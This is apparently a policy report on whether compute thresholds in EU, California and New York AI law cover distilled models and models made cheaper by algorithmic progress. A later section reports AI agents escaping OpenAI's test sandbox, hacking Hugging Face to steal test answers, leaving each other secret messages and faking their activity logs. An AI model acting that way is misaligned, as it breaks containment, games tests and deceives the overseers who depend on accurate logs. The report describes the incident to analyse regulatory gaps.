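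A different rule applies if the developer reuses the teacher's parameters. The European Commission then counts the compute used to train those parameters, even if they serve only as a starting point. DistilBERT, for example, started from layers copied from BERT. If a student started that way from a teacher trained with 10^26 FLOP, all 10^26 would presumably count toward the student's total, while none would count if the student started from random values and learned much the same from the teacher's outputs. The Commission's guidelines don't specify which rule takes priority when a developer both copies parameters and distils.

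California's statute, as copied in AGORA's database entry *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), doesn't mention teacher models. A student trained from scratch is a new model with its own training run, so the natural reading is that the teacher's training compute doesn't count. A student cut down from the teacher's parameters looks more like a modified version of the teacher. The law counts an earlier model's training compute along with that of the modifications, so the teacher's compute might count toward this student's total.

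| Use of compute | EU guidelines | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Training the teacher | Need not count | No mention | No mention |
| Running the teacher to write private training data | Counts | No mention | No mention |
| Training behind parameters copied into the student | Counts | Arguably counts, as a modification | Arguably counts, as a modification |

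There are good reasons to exclude the teacher's training compute. If it counted in full, a tiny model for mobile phones would be presumed to pose a systemic risk just because its developer had used a frontier model to write practice questions. Developers also rarely know how much compute a rival's model took to train. But excluding it means that the law treats a model distilled from the best model in the world like any other model trained with 10^24 FLOP, even though, according to researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, the teacher's compute largely determines what the student can learn.

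In Europe, the provider of such a student still has some duties. A language model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP normally counts as a general-purpose model, so its provider has to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The provider also has to keep technical documentation, unless it releases the model as open source. The European Commission can place a model below 10^25 FLOP in the strict category, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but only if the model's capabilities or impact match those of the leading models. A student one generation behind its teacher might not meet that standard, even if the teacher was dangerous when it came out.

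A company that fine-tunes someone else's open model on a teacher's solutions may have no duties. In the example, generating the solutions and training on them adds about 4% to the student's compute, far below the one-third increase that would make the company a provider.

### New York's deleted clause

New York is the only state that tried to cover distilled models explicitly. The RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed in December 2025 also applied to models made from a frontier model by "knowledge distillation" if the distillation compute cost more than $5 million, according to the law firm Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). The Act defined the technique as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This definition covered both forms of distillation, but developers could argue that it excluded weaker student models.

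New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the original article, including the distillation clause, and replaced it with a definition based on 10^26 operations alone. The law firm Cooley confirms in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) that the amendment removed the clause. The governor signed the amendment in March, before any of the original Act had taken effect, so the clause never applied to anyone.

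The clause might not have caught the student in the example anyway. In a worked case in the Commission's guidelines, 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips amount to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP takes about 570,000 hours, which would cost $1.7 million at $3 an hour. The cost would reach $5 million only at nearly $9 an hour. At $3 an hour, the clause would have applied from about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A student that matched its teacher's probabilities throughout training would have cost about $16 million if running the teacher counted, so the clause would have covered it. As in Europe, the cheaper and more accessible method would not have been covered.

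The original Act also placed its duties on large developers, which Cooley describes as companies that had spent more than $5 million on one frontier model and more than $100 million in total. It would not have covered a small company that distilled a frontier model. The distillation clause would mainly have covered small models that big companies distil from their own large ones, and those companies were already subject to the law. Deleting the clause therefore weakened the law less than it might appear, but it removed the only provision in either New York's or California's law that covered a model because of the model it was distilled from.

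### The dispute over Chinese models

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with the model.

MiniMax accounted for most of the total, with more than 13 million exchanges aimed at programming and tool use. Anthropic says it detected this campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges covered programming, data analysis, computer vision and agentic tasks. In a later phase, according to Anthropic, Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

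DeepSeek's campaign was much smaller, at just over 150,000 exchanges. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used some of them to have Claude write out the reasoning behind finished answers, which produces the kind of material a student model needs. It used others to have Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so that Claude served as a reward model for DeepSeek's reinforcement learning. A teacher used this way shapes what the student learns by grading the student's own attempts, without writing the solutions itself.

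Anthropic attributes each campaign to a specific developer with "high confidence", based on network addresses, account data and, in some cases, observations by other companies. The allegations may be true, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence. Anthropic also has an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with the three companies and supports the export controls on advanced chips that it says distillation undermines.

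Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method, and says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Its complaint is that the companies distilled its models without permission. Fortune (2026) asked where "industry standard practice begins" and reported the complaint as an allegation that the companies had violated corporate law, but Anthropic's statement refers only to its terms of service and its regional restrictions on access.

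The larger claim is that these laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges isn't enough to test this. If each exchange yielded 5,000 tokens, the 16 million exchanges would total 80 billion, about 1% of the text that the 20-billion-parameter student trained on. Even that small share could matter, because s1 needed very few examples and a grader can influence a whole reinforcement learning run. Measuring Claude's contribution would require comparing the resulting models with versions trained without its outputs.

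Based on these figures, such copying would have little effect on a compute count. If Claude had 500 billion active parameters (Anthropic doesn't publish the number), generating 80 billion tokens across all three campaigns would take 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the European threshold.

### Whether covering the teacher is enough

Supporters of thresholds can answer that a student model needs a teacher, and that if training the teacher took more than 10^26 FLOP, its developer has already had to test and report on it. Regulators would then know the capability exists before any student model acquires it, even if no law covers the student models.

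This defence works well when the threshold is used to identify the most capable models of the day. A student that only imitates its teacher usually remains somewhat less capable, so a list of models above the threshold would still include the leaders. The defence is weaker when developers do more than imitate. They can start with a teacher's solutions and continue with reinforcement learning, or combine the strengths of several teachers. A student can also teach other models. In Ord's loop, a developer boosts a model with extra inference and trains a successor on the results, which could make each generation more capable than the last. If every successor starts from random weights, the European count includes the compute used to generate the boosted answers but excludes the compute used to train any earlier generation.

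The defence also assumes that if a threshold covers a teacher, the public will learn about it. California requires a transparency report when a developer makes a frontier model available to others. A company that kept its teacher private and sold only students trained from scratch would owe no such report on the teacher, which it hadn't released, or on the students, which wouldn't be frontier models. The students wouldn't have to wait for a finished teacher either. Meta trained Llama 4 Maverick alongside its teacher, Behemoth, which the Epoch AI and Google DeepMind writers call codistillation. A large developer would still have to send California summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using the teacher internally, normally every three months. In Europe, a private teacher might count as being on the market, because the European Commission includes models used in internal processes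 that are essential to a product or service for others. It is debatable whether writing training data for a product is such a process.

The defence fails if the threshold has to cover every dangerous model, mainly because duties on the teacher do little to control the models distilled from it. A company can watch for misuse of its own service and block suspicious users, but it can't do this for a student that someone else has downloaded. Anthropic says that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. A teacher's safeguards may still limit what the student learns. If the teacher refuses to discuss biological weapons, its solutions contain nothing about them, and the student has to get that knowledge elsewhere. This offers little protection against hacking, which draws on the programming skills that the alleged distillation campaigns targeted.

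The wording of the California and New York statutes limits the defence further. Under both, a catastrophic risk has to arise from an incident in which "a frontier model" does the harm. A student trained with 10^24 FLOP isn't a frontier model, so the teacher's developer apparently doesn't have to assess what such copies of its model might do. The security provisions concern theft of the model's parameters, and distillation takes only its answers, so even a campaign of 16 million exchanges wouldn't in itself be a critical safety incident that the developer had to report.

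New York considered closing this gap with a March 2025 Senate bill that would have required developers to describe how they tested whether their model could be used to create another dangerous model. The 2026 amendment omits this testing from its list of topics for a safety framework. Cooley notes that the amendment also removed a ban on releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers of covered teacher models now mostly have a duty to publish and report. A regulator can learn from these disclosures that a capability is likely to spread, but the duty gives it no power to stop the copying.

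Regulators have no reliable way to identify distilled models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares the European, American and British approaches and finds that all three rely on figures from developers. None has an independent technical means of checking whether someone has used distillation to stay below a threshold. A cloud provider's records can confirm that a training run used 10^24 FLOP, but they don't show which model's outputs were used as training data.

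## The falling training compute needed for a given capability

Better training methods, which researchers call algorithmic progress, let a developer reach an existing capability from scratch with less compute than the first developer needed. Unlike distillation, they can bring that capability under a compute threshold without someone first training a teacher model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls between 3-fold and 60-fold a year. At those rates, it would fall between 9-fold and 3,600-fold over two years.

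Barnett, who works at MIRI, wants governments to keep the option of banning training runs above a set number of FLOP. As algorithms improve, dangerous models become possible below the threshold, so governments have to lower it. Eventually developers can train those models on small clusters of chips that nobody monitors. Governments can't make researchers forget a method, and Barnett classes algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

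### What each estimate holds fixed

Every estimate compares the compute that models from different years needed to reach the same performance. Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from differing definitions of "the same performance".

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the low figure. It uses more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text, and fits a scaling law in which each FLOP becomes more useful over time. The compute needed to reach a given loss on these texts halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold fall per year. The 95% interval is 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold fall per year. The study covers only pre-training, so it leaves out reasoning training.

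The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025), a post for MIRI. Scher calls it a quick analysis that might contain major mistakes. He measured capability by a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which both pre-training and reasoning training can raise. For each score level (5, 10, 15 and so on), he selected the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them. The models date from March 2023 to September 2025.

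The estimated yearly fall varied widely between capability levels. At a score of 20, it was 8.6-fold, based on eight models released over 28 months. At 45, it was nearly 30,000-fold, based on six models released within seven months. Scher averaged the estimates using weights chosen by judgement and got 57-fold, rounded to 60. The median was 16-fold. Without the estimate at 45, the weighted average drops to about 25-fold.

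Short intervals are a general problem with this method. If two models released a month apart differ fivefold in compute, converting that to a yearly rate gives 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns of this error. It also does the reverse, holding training compute fixed and measuring how much capability rises, and again gets a wide range, from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on its capability scale.

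In the discussion below Scher's post, a critic objected that the results depended on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers were widely believed to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Scher reran the analysis without them. The median stayed at 16-fold and the weighted average fell to 44-fold, and the critic withdrew the claim. Other objections remained. Later developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and a reasoning model may reach an old score partly by using more inference compute. That extra inference compute inflates an estimate of training efficiency, but a regulator would still face a model that reached the old score with less compute counted toward a threshold.

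Scher and the critic ended up with similar estimates. The critic agreed that threefold was too low for the rate at which developers catch up with an existing capability, and forecast that the training compute needed to reach one high score level would fall roughly 13-fold over the following year. Scher forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

Distillation also raises Scher's figure, because estimates of a student's training compute normally exclude the teacher's. Leaving out the teacher's compute gives something closer to the right measure for a legal threshold, since the European count excludes it too, although it would be a flaw in a study of scientific progress.

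A controlled experiment gives the lowest recent estimate. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of published recipes and public datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency and better models for a 3.7-fold gain. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. But the largest run used 10^19 FLOP, a ten-millionth of California's threshold.

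| Study | Performance held fixed | Models compared | Fall in compute per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks | Small models using methods and data from 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Loss on two text collections | Language models from 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Scher, median | Intelligence Index score | Language models from 2023–2025 | 16-fold |
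| Scher, weighted average | Intelligence Index score | Language models from 2023–2025 | 57-fold |

Several other estimates are near the bottom of the range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, notes that Ho and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues and Dario Amodei all estimate about three- or fourfold a year. That agreement is weaker than it looks, because Gundlach and colleagues measured the price of running models and Amodei was guessing. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that compute needs fall severalfold a year, possibly tenfold or more, and that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost an order of magnitude.

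The estimates also depend on how hard the target is. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, which concerns image recognition, explains that an easy target makes better methods look unimportant, because early designs could have reached it with a bit more compute. An early design might need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, so nearly all the improvement appears to come from methods. Regulators mostly care about hard targets, such as expert help with a weapon, so the low estimates may be too low for their purposes.

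### Gains that depend on scale

A single yearly rate also assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. Its experiments and extrapolations suggest that two changes could account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023: the switch from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, and a new balance between the number of parameters and the amount of training data. Both save a larger proportion of compute in larger runs.

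Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the idea with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts design might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25. A capability that used to take 4 × 10^25 FLOP would then take 10^25, while one that used to take 1.1 × 10^20 would take 10^20. Compute needs would fall fastest near the legal thresholds, and more slowly as they dropped to scales where the method helps less.

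Patel and Han suspect that careful data filtering, by contrast, matters most for small models, which have little room for useless text, and that a very large model can gain more from a bigger dataset of lower average quality. They also point out that many improvements to model design mainly made larger training runs possible, by keeping them stable and within memory limits. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP can't detect that benefit. None of these studies directly measures the rate of progress at 10^26 FLOP, where the American threshold lies.

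Scale-dependence also affects how long the trend can last. If a method saves a larger share of compute in larger training runs, and runs grow every year, efficiency will seem to improve steadily even if nobody invents anything new. These gains would slow if training compute grew more slowly.

### How quickly a fixed threshold ages

Suppose a capability takes C₀ FLOP to reach today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it takes

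C(t) = C₀ ÷ g^t

The requirement has fallen tenfold when g^t = 10, so

Time for a tenfold fall = ln 10 ÷ ln g years

For a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today, this is how long the requirement takes to reach the European threshold of 10^25.

| Fall per year (g) | Time from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP | Requirement after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 3.6 years | 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
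| 16 | 10 months | 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 60 | 6.7 months | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

California's governor approved SB 53 about 14 months ago. If a capability took 10^26 FLOP to train then, it now takes 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the threefold rate, 3.9 × 10^24 at the 16-fold rate and 8.4 × 10^23 at the 60-fold rate. A yearly review of the threshold, like California's, could roughly keep up with the threefold rate. At the other two rates, the requirement would fall more than tenfold between reviews.

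Barnett imagines the process ending when a single consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A card that performs 10^14 useful operations per second would complete about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in a year. The training compute for a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would fall to that level in about nine and a half years at the threefold rate, and in two and a half at the 60-fold rate. These estimates extrapolate the formula a long way. If gains shrink at smaller scales, the requirement would take longer to fall that far, and might never do so.

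The rate could also rise. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. The formula describes a steady trend, so one large breakthrough could make a threshold obsolete much sooner than the table suggests.

### The growth of the largest training runs

While the compute needed to match existing capabilities falls, frontier developers are using more. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold over 13 years. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates almost the same growth rate, 4.1-fold a year, for notable models in general.

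Both rates come from research published in 2024, and growth since then has been uneven. OpenAI, for example, trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. Developers rarely publish their totals, though the next section examines what Anthropic has disclosed about Claude's. The fourfold annual rate is therefore a long-run average that may not describe 2026 well.

Suppose the largest run today uses 10^26 FLOP and produces a capability that no smaller run could. The next two years would look like this if training runs kept growing fourfold a year:

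| | Today | In two years, if needs fall 3-fold a year | In two years, if needs fall 60-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 10^26 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^27 FLOP |
| Compute needed for today's best capability | 10^26 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Ratio between them | 1 | 144 | 57,600 |

On the first day, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP both singles out the largest training run and covers every model with that run's capability. Two years later, even at the slow rate, no single threshold could do both. A legislature would have to raise it to about 1.6 × 10^27 to single out the largest run, or lower it to about 1.1 × 10^25 to cover every model with the old capability. At the fast rate, the lower threshold would be below the 10^23 FLOP at which the Commission normally starts to treat a language model as general-purpose, so it would cover a great many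 ordinary models.

### Wider access and a higher frontier

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of greater efficiency that people debating thresholds often conflate. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given capability, and the performance effect is that each developer can get more capability from its own budget. The best-funded developers gain from the performance effect as much as anyone, so they can reach new capabilities first even while existing ones spread to other developers.

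Suppose a large developer trains with 4 × 10^26 FLOP and a small one with 10^25, and better methods make every FLOP three times as effective. The compute counted toward a legal threshold stays the same for both, but the small developer can now build a model that used to take 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The large one can build a model that would have taken 1.2 × 10^27, which may be something nobody has built before. The small developer has come closer to the large one's old model, but the large one's new model still has 40 times as much effective compute as the small one's.

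The access effect undermines the absolute job of a threshold because more developers each year can build the old capability while staying below it. Falling chip prices also let more developers afford that capability, and Pilz, Heim and Brown count them as part of efficiency. But cheaper chips don't reduce the FLOP a model needs, so a FLOP threshold could still cover a poorer developer that needed 10^26 FLOP and could now afford it. Only better methods let that developer build the same capability while staying under the threshold.

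The performance effect helps a threshold identify the most capable models relative to others. If everyone has the same methods, the developer with the most compute still has the best model, and a regulator that watches the largest runs will usually see a new danger there first. The ageing formula gives a rough estimate of how much warning this provides. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute catches up with the leader's current model after 2.1 years if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, or after less than seven months if it falls 60-fold. If the follower's own compute also grows fourfold a year, those times shrink to about 11 and 5 months. Pilz, Heim and Brown think governments should use the interval to prepare defences for when the capability is widely available.

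Developers don't all have the same methods, though. The critic of Scher's post assumed that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 used far more compute than their abilities required, and that DeepSeek's models use less than most. These differences change how models rank by compute without changing what they can do. Scale-dependent methods reduce the problem, because a small developer gains less from copying them. A secret method that works well at modest scale would make it worse, because the company that had it could reach the frontier from below the threshold, and its rivals couldn't respond by using the same method in bigger runs.

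### What OpenAI's loss data show about compute

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which OpenAI's chief scientist published on 22 November, gives the pre-training loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code that the models hadn't trained on. At first, the figures look like direct evidence of faster algorithmic progress.

Two days later, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. They fitted two straight lines to the published losses by release date, leaving out one internal OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Since loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the correct next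 token, the geometric mean of that probability rose by about 2% a year in the first period and 17% a year in the second.

The sevenfold figure can't go into the ageing formula, because the chart shows loss against time, without saying how much compute each model took. A fall in loss reflects what researchers call effective compute:

Effective compute = training compute × efficiency of the methods

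Suppose a new model predicts code as well as the old methods would with 100 times the compute. OpenAI might have used 100 times as many FLOP with the old methods, ten times as many with methods ten times as good, or the same number with methods 100 times as good. The loss would be the same in all three cases, but the training compute counted under the law would be 100 times as high in the first case and unchanged in the last. The same data could therefore mean that thresholds are working well or that they are quickly becoming useless. Raschka asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis, which would do much to settle the question.

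The first period seems to have been unusually slow. This inference assumes that each tenfold rise in effective compute lowers loss by the same amount, which is generous, since returns normally diminish. If OpenAI's effective compute had been growing 12-fold a year before 2026 (fourfold from larger runs and threefold from better methods), a decline in loss 7.1 times as steep would need growth of about 46 million-fold a year, which nobody can have achieved. If it had been growing only 1.5-fold a year, the steeper decline would need about 18-fold growth, which is believable.

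Mowshowitz (2026) gives a consistent reading of the chart in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and the rapid improvement began with GPT-5.3. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came almost entirely from later stages of training.

In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous LessWrong commenter gw (2026) offers an explanation that needs no sudden acceleration in research. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, while also using much more compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud as the product of two years of research. The model dates from around March 2026, close to the bend in METR's chart. gw doesn't claim to have proved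 this account, only that others should rule it out first. It seems the most natural reading of the public facts, and it would make the steep decline partly a one-off recovery.

The measurements also have weaknesses. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen code to test on, and Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz doubts that it is. OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so if the newer tokens are longer and the chart doesn't correct for this, it would understate progress in the first period and exaggerate the later acceleration.

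Loss is also an incomplete guide to capability, as the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3 showed. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that, among open-weight reasoning models whose base versions had the same loss, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If closed models behave similarly, the compute needed for a given capability could fall substantially without any change in pre-training.

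OpenAI's loss data show an acceleration that does not appear in the Epoch index. METR researchers proposed an explanation on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). They suggest that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, so a better base model need not raise benchmark scores by a corresponding amount. METR calls this a hypothesis and says it reviewed it less thoroughly than its usual research.

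## What California's threshold missed in 2026

Two events in 2026 showed how much SB 53, California's frontier AI law, leaves out. In July, AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company, and the state said the law did not require a report. The attack went unreported mainly because of how the law defines an incident, rather than because of its compute threshold. In December, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP, which is below that threshold.

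### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that about 700 agents took part to try to steal the answers to the test.

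Under SB 53, developers report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which suggests that Snow was referring to the type of incident rather than the amount of compute used to train the models. The statute recognises four types of critical safety incident.

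| Reportable incident under SB 53 | The Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their alteration or theft, resulting in death or injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | No reported harm on this scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model, causing death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but with no reported injury |
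| A frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The first three types require physical injury or enormous damage, so the attack would have fallen outside them whatever the models' training compute.

The deception category is harder to dismiss. METR and Redwood Research, another research organisation, investigated with OpenAI's permission and found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. The law's exclusion for safety evaluations applies only to the deception category, and only when the developer designed the evaluation to elicit deception. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, saying that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.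 But OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, so a regulator could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply. The deception would also have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The law's list of catastrophic conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and evading the developer's control, but there must also be a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

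Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings in late August, and legislators at the hearing had an incomplete summary of the law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), the background paper for the hearing, describes reportable incidents as those causing death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage, and leaves out deception.

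State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024, arguing that a law limited to the most expensive and largest models "could give the public a false sense of security". If Wiener is right, the problem in July was probably the incident rules, since SB 1047 was also limited by model size.

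### Whether the models were above 10^26 FLOP

All four types of incident concern a "frontier model", so the compute threshold is a separate condition. The duty to report covers incidents involving "one or more" of a developer's frontier models, so one model above 10^26 FLOP would be enough to meet that condition. OpenAI said that the attack involved a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model it had not yet released. An unreleased model above the threshold would also count, because the reporting form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use.

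Large AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, and outsiders can't tell whether either model was above the threshold. The two conditions combine as follows:

| | At least one model involved was above 10^26 FLOP | All were at or below it |
|---|---|---|
| Current definition of an incident | A duty to report only if the deception category applies | No duty |
| Definition widened to include loss of control without injury | A duty to report | No duty |

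Under the state's interpretation, the definition of an incident alone excluded the attack. The compute threshold may also have excluded it, but the public evidence isn't enough to confirm that.

At the hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, also said it was "no secret" that no frontier company met SB 53's thresholds when the law passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Mission Local took her to mean levels of threat, but the remark makes at least as much sense if she meant compute.

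Even a duty to report would not necessarily have informed the public. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services has to publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027. The state would have learned more, though, which was a large part of the law's purpose. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to implement SB 53, describes the law as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. It recommends ensuring that governments receive enough information about serious incidents, and treats which companies to cover as one of the main choices still to make.

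### The state's response

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. *'Autonomous' Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (2026), published by San Jose Inside, reports that the suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested a dangerous product without proper oversight and misled the public about it. This general law applies regardless of training compute, but the state is using it after the harm, whereas SB 53 was supposed to provide information earlier.

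In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on 18 September, Newsom had already told the Government Operations Agency to report by 16 November on possible amendments to the AI laws. One would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large frontier developers had recently reported. The others concerned on-site auditors, independent checks of safety documents and a "kill switch" for frontier models. The order doesn't mention the compute threshold. It calls the companies large frontier developers, which seems to imply that each had trained, or started to train, at least one model above 10^26 FLOP, but it doesn't specify whether those models were involved in the incidents.

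The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out that November. The agency consulted the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the announcement, Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends the following changes:

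- The state would set baseline safety standards, and independent organisations would test companies' models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of safety incidents and prepare verified ways to shut down their models, and the state could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

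Mandatory independent oversight would restore a kind of check that the Legislature removed from SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, legislators addressed objections to the bill by dropping a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030.

The announcement says that the baseline safety standards should apply to "all AI companies". If the Legislature adopted that literally, training compute would no longer determine which companies the standards cover. But the announcement also says the oversight is for "powerful AI models", which a statute would need some way to identify.

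Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for safety as the company scales up its models, made the most direct criticism of the compute threshold in connection with the July attack. He said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. That goes further than the state's public explanation in August and September. McCandlish also said that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures, so his claim would need to rest on information from OpenAI or the state. Even if every model involved was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold was only one of the obstacles to a reporting duty.

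The agency's report is separate from the annual review by the Department of Technology, which is part of the same agency. The first review is due by 1 January 2027. Under SB 53, the Department reviews the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and follow any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow. The Department can therefore recommend a new compute threshold, but its required review doesn't include the definition of a critical safety incident. In the order, the governor asked for advice on the incident definition but didn't mention compute. The Legislature would need to change both the threshold and the incident definition to be sure of covering another attack like July's by models below the current threshold.

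### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December, McCandlish wrote that people outside Anthropic generally overestimate how much compute it uses to train Claude. Most of the Claude models that the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took considerably less. Some of the models under 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms as well as more compute, so compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than people assume. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithms research, possibly without much larger training runs. On this view, compute remains an essential input, but regulators should also consider what models can do and how much AI is accelerating research.

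The disclosure is a serious problem for a threshold's relative purpose, which is to identify the most capable models of the day. If a model advances the frontier with less than 10^26 FLOP, California's definition misses the kind of model the Legislature said it wanted to track. The earlier estimates of falling compute requirements mostly describe how little compute developers need to reach existing capabilities, whereas McCandlish is describing new ones.

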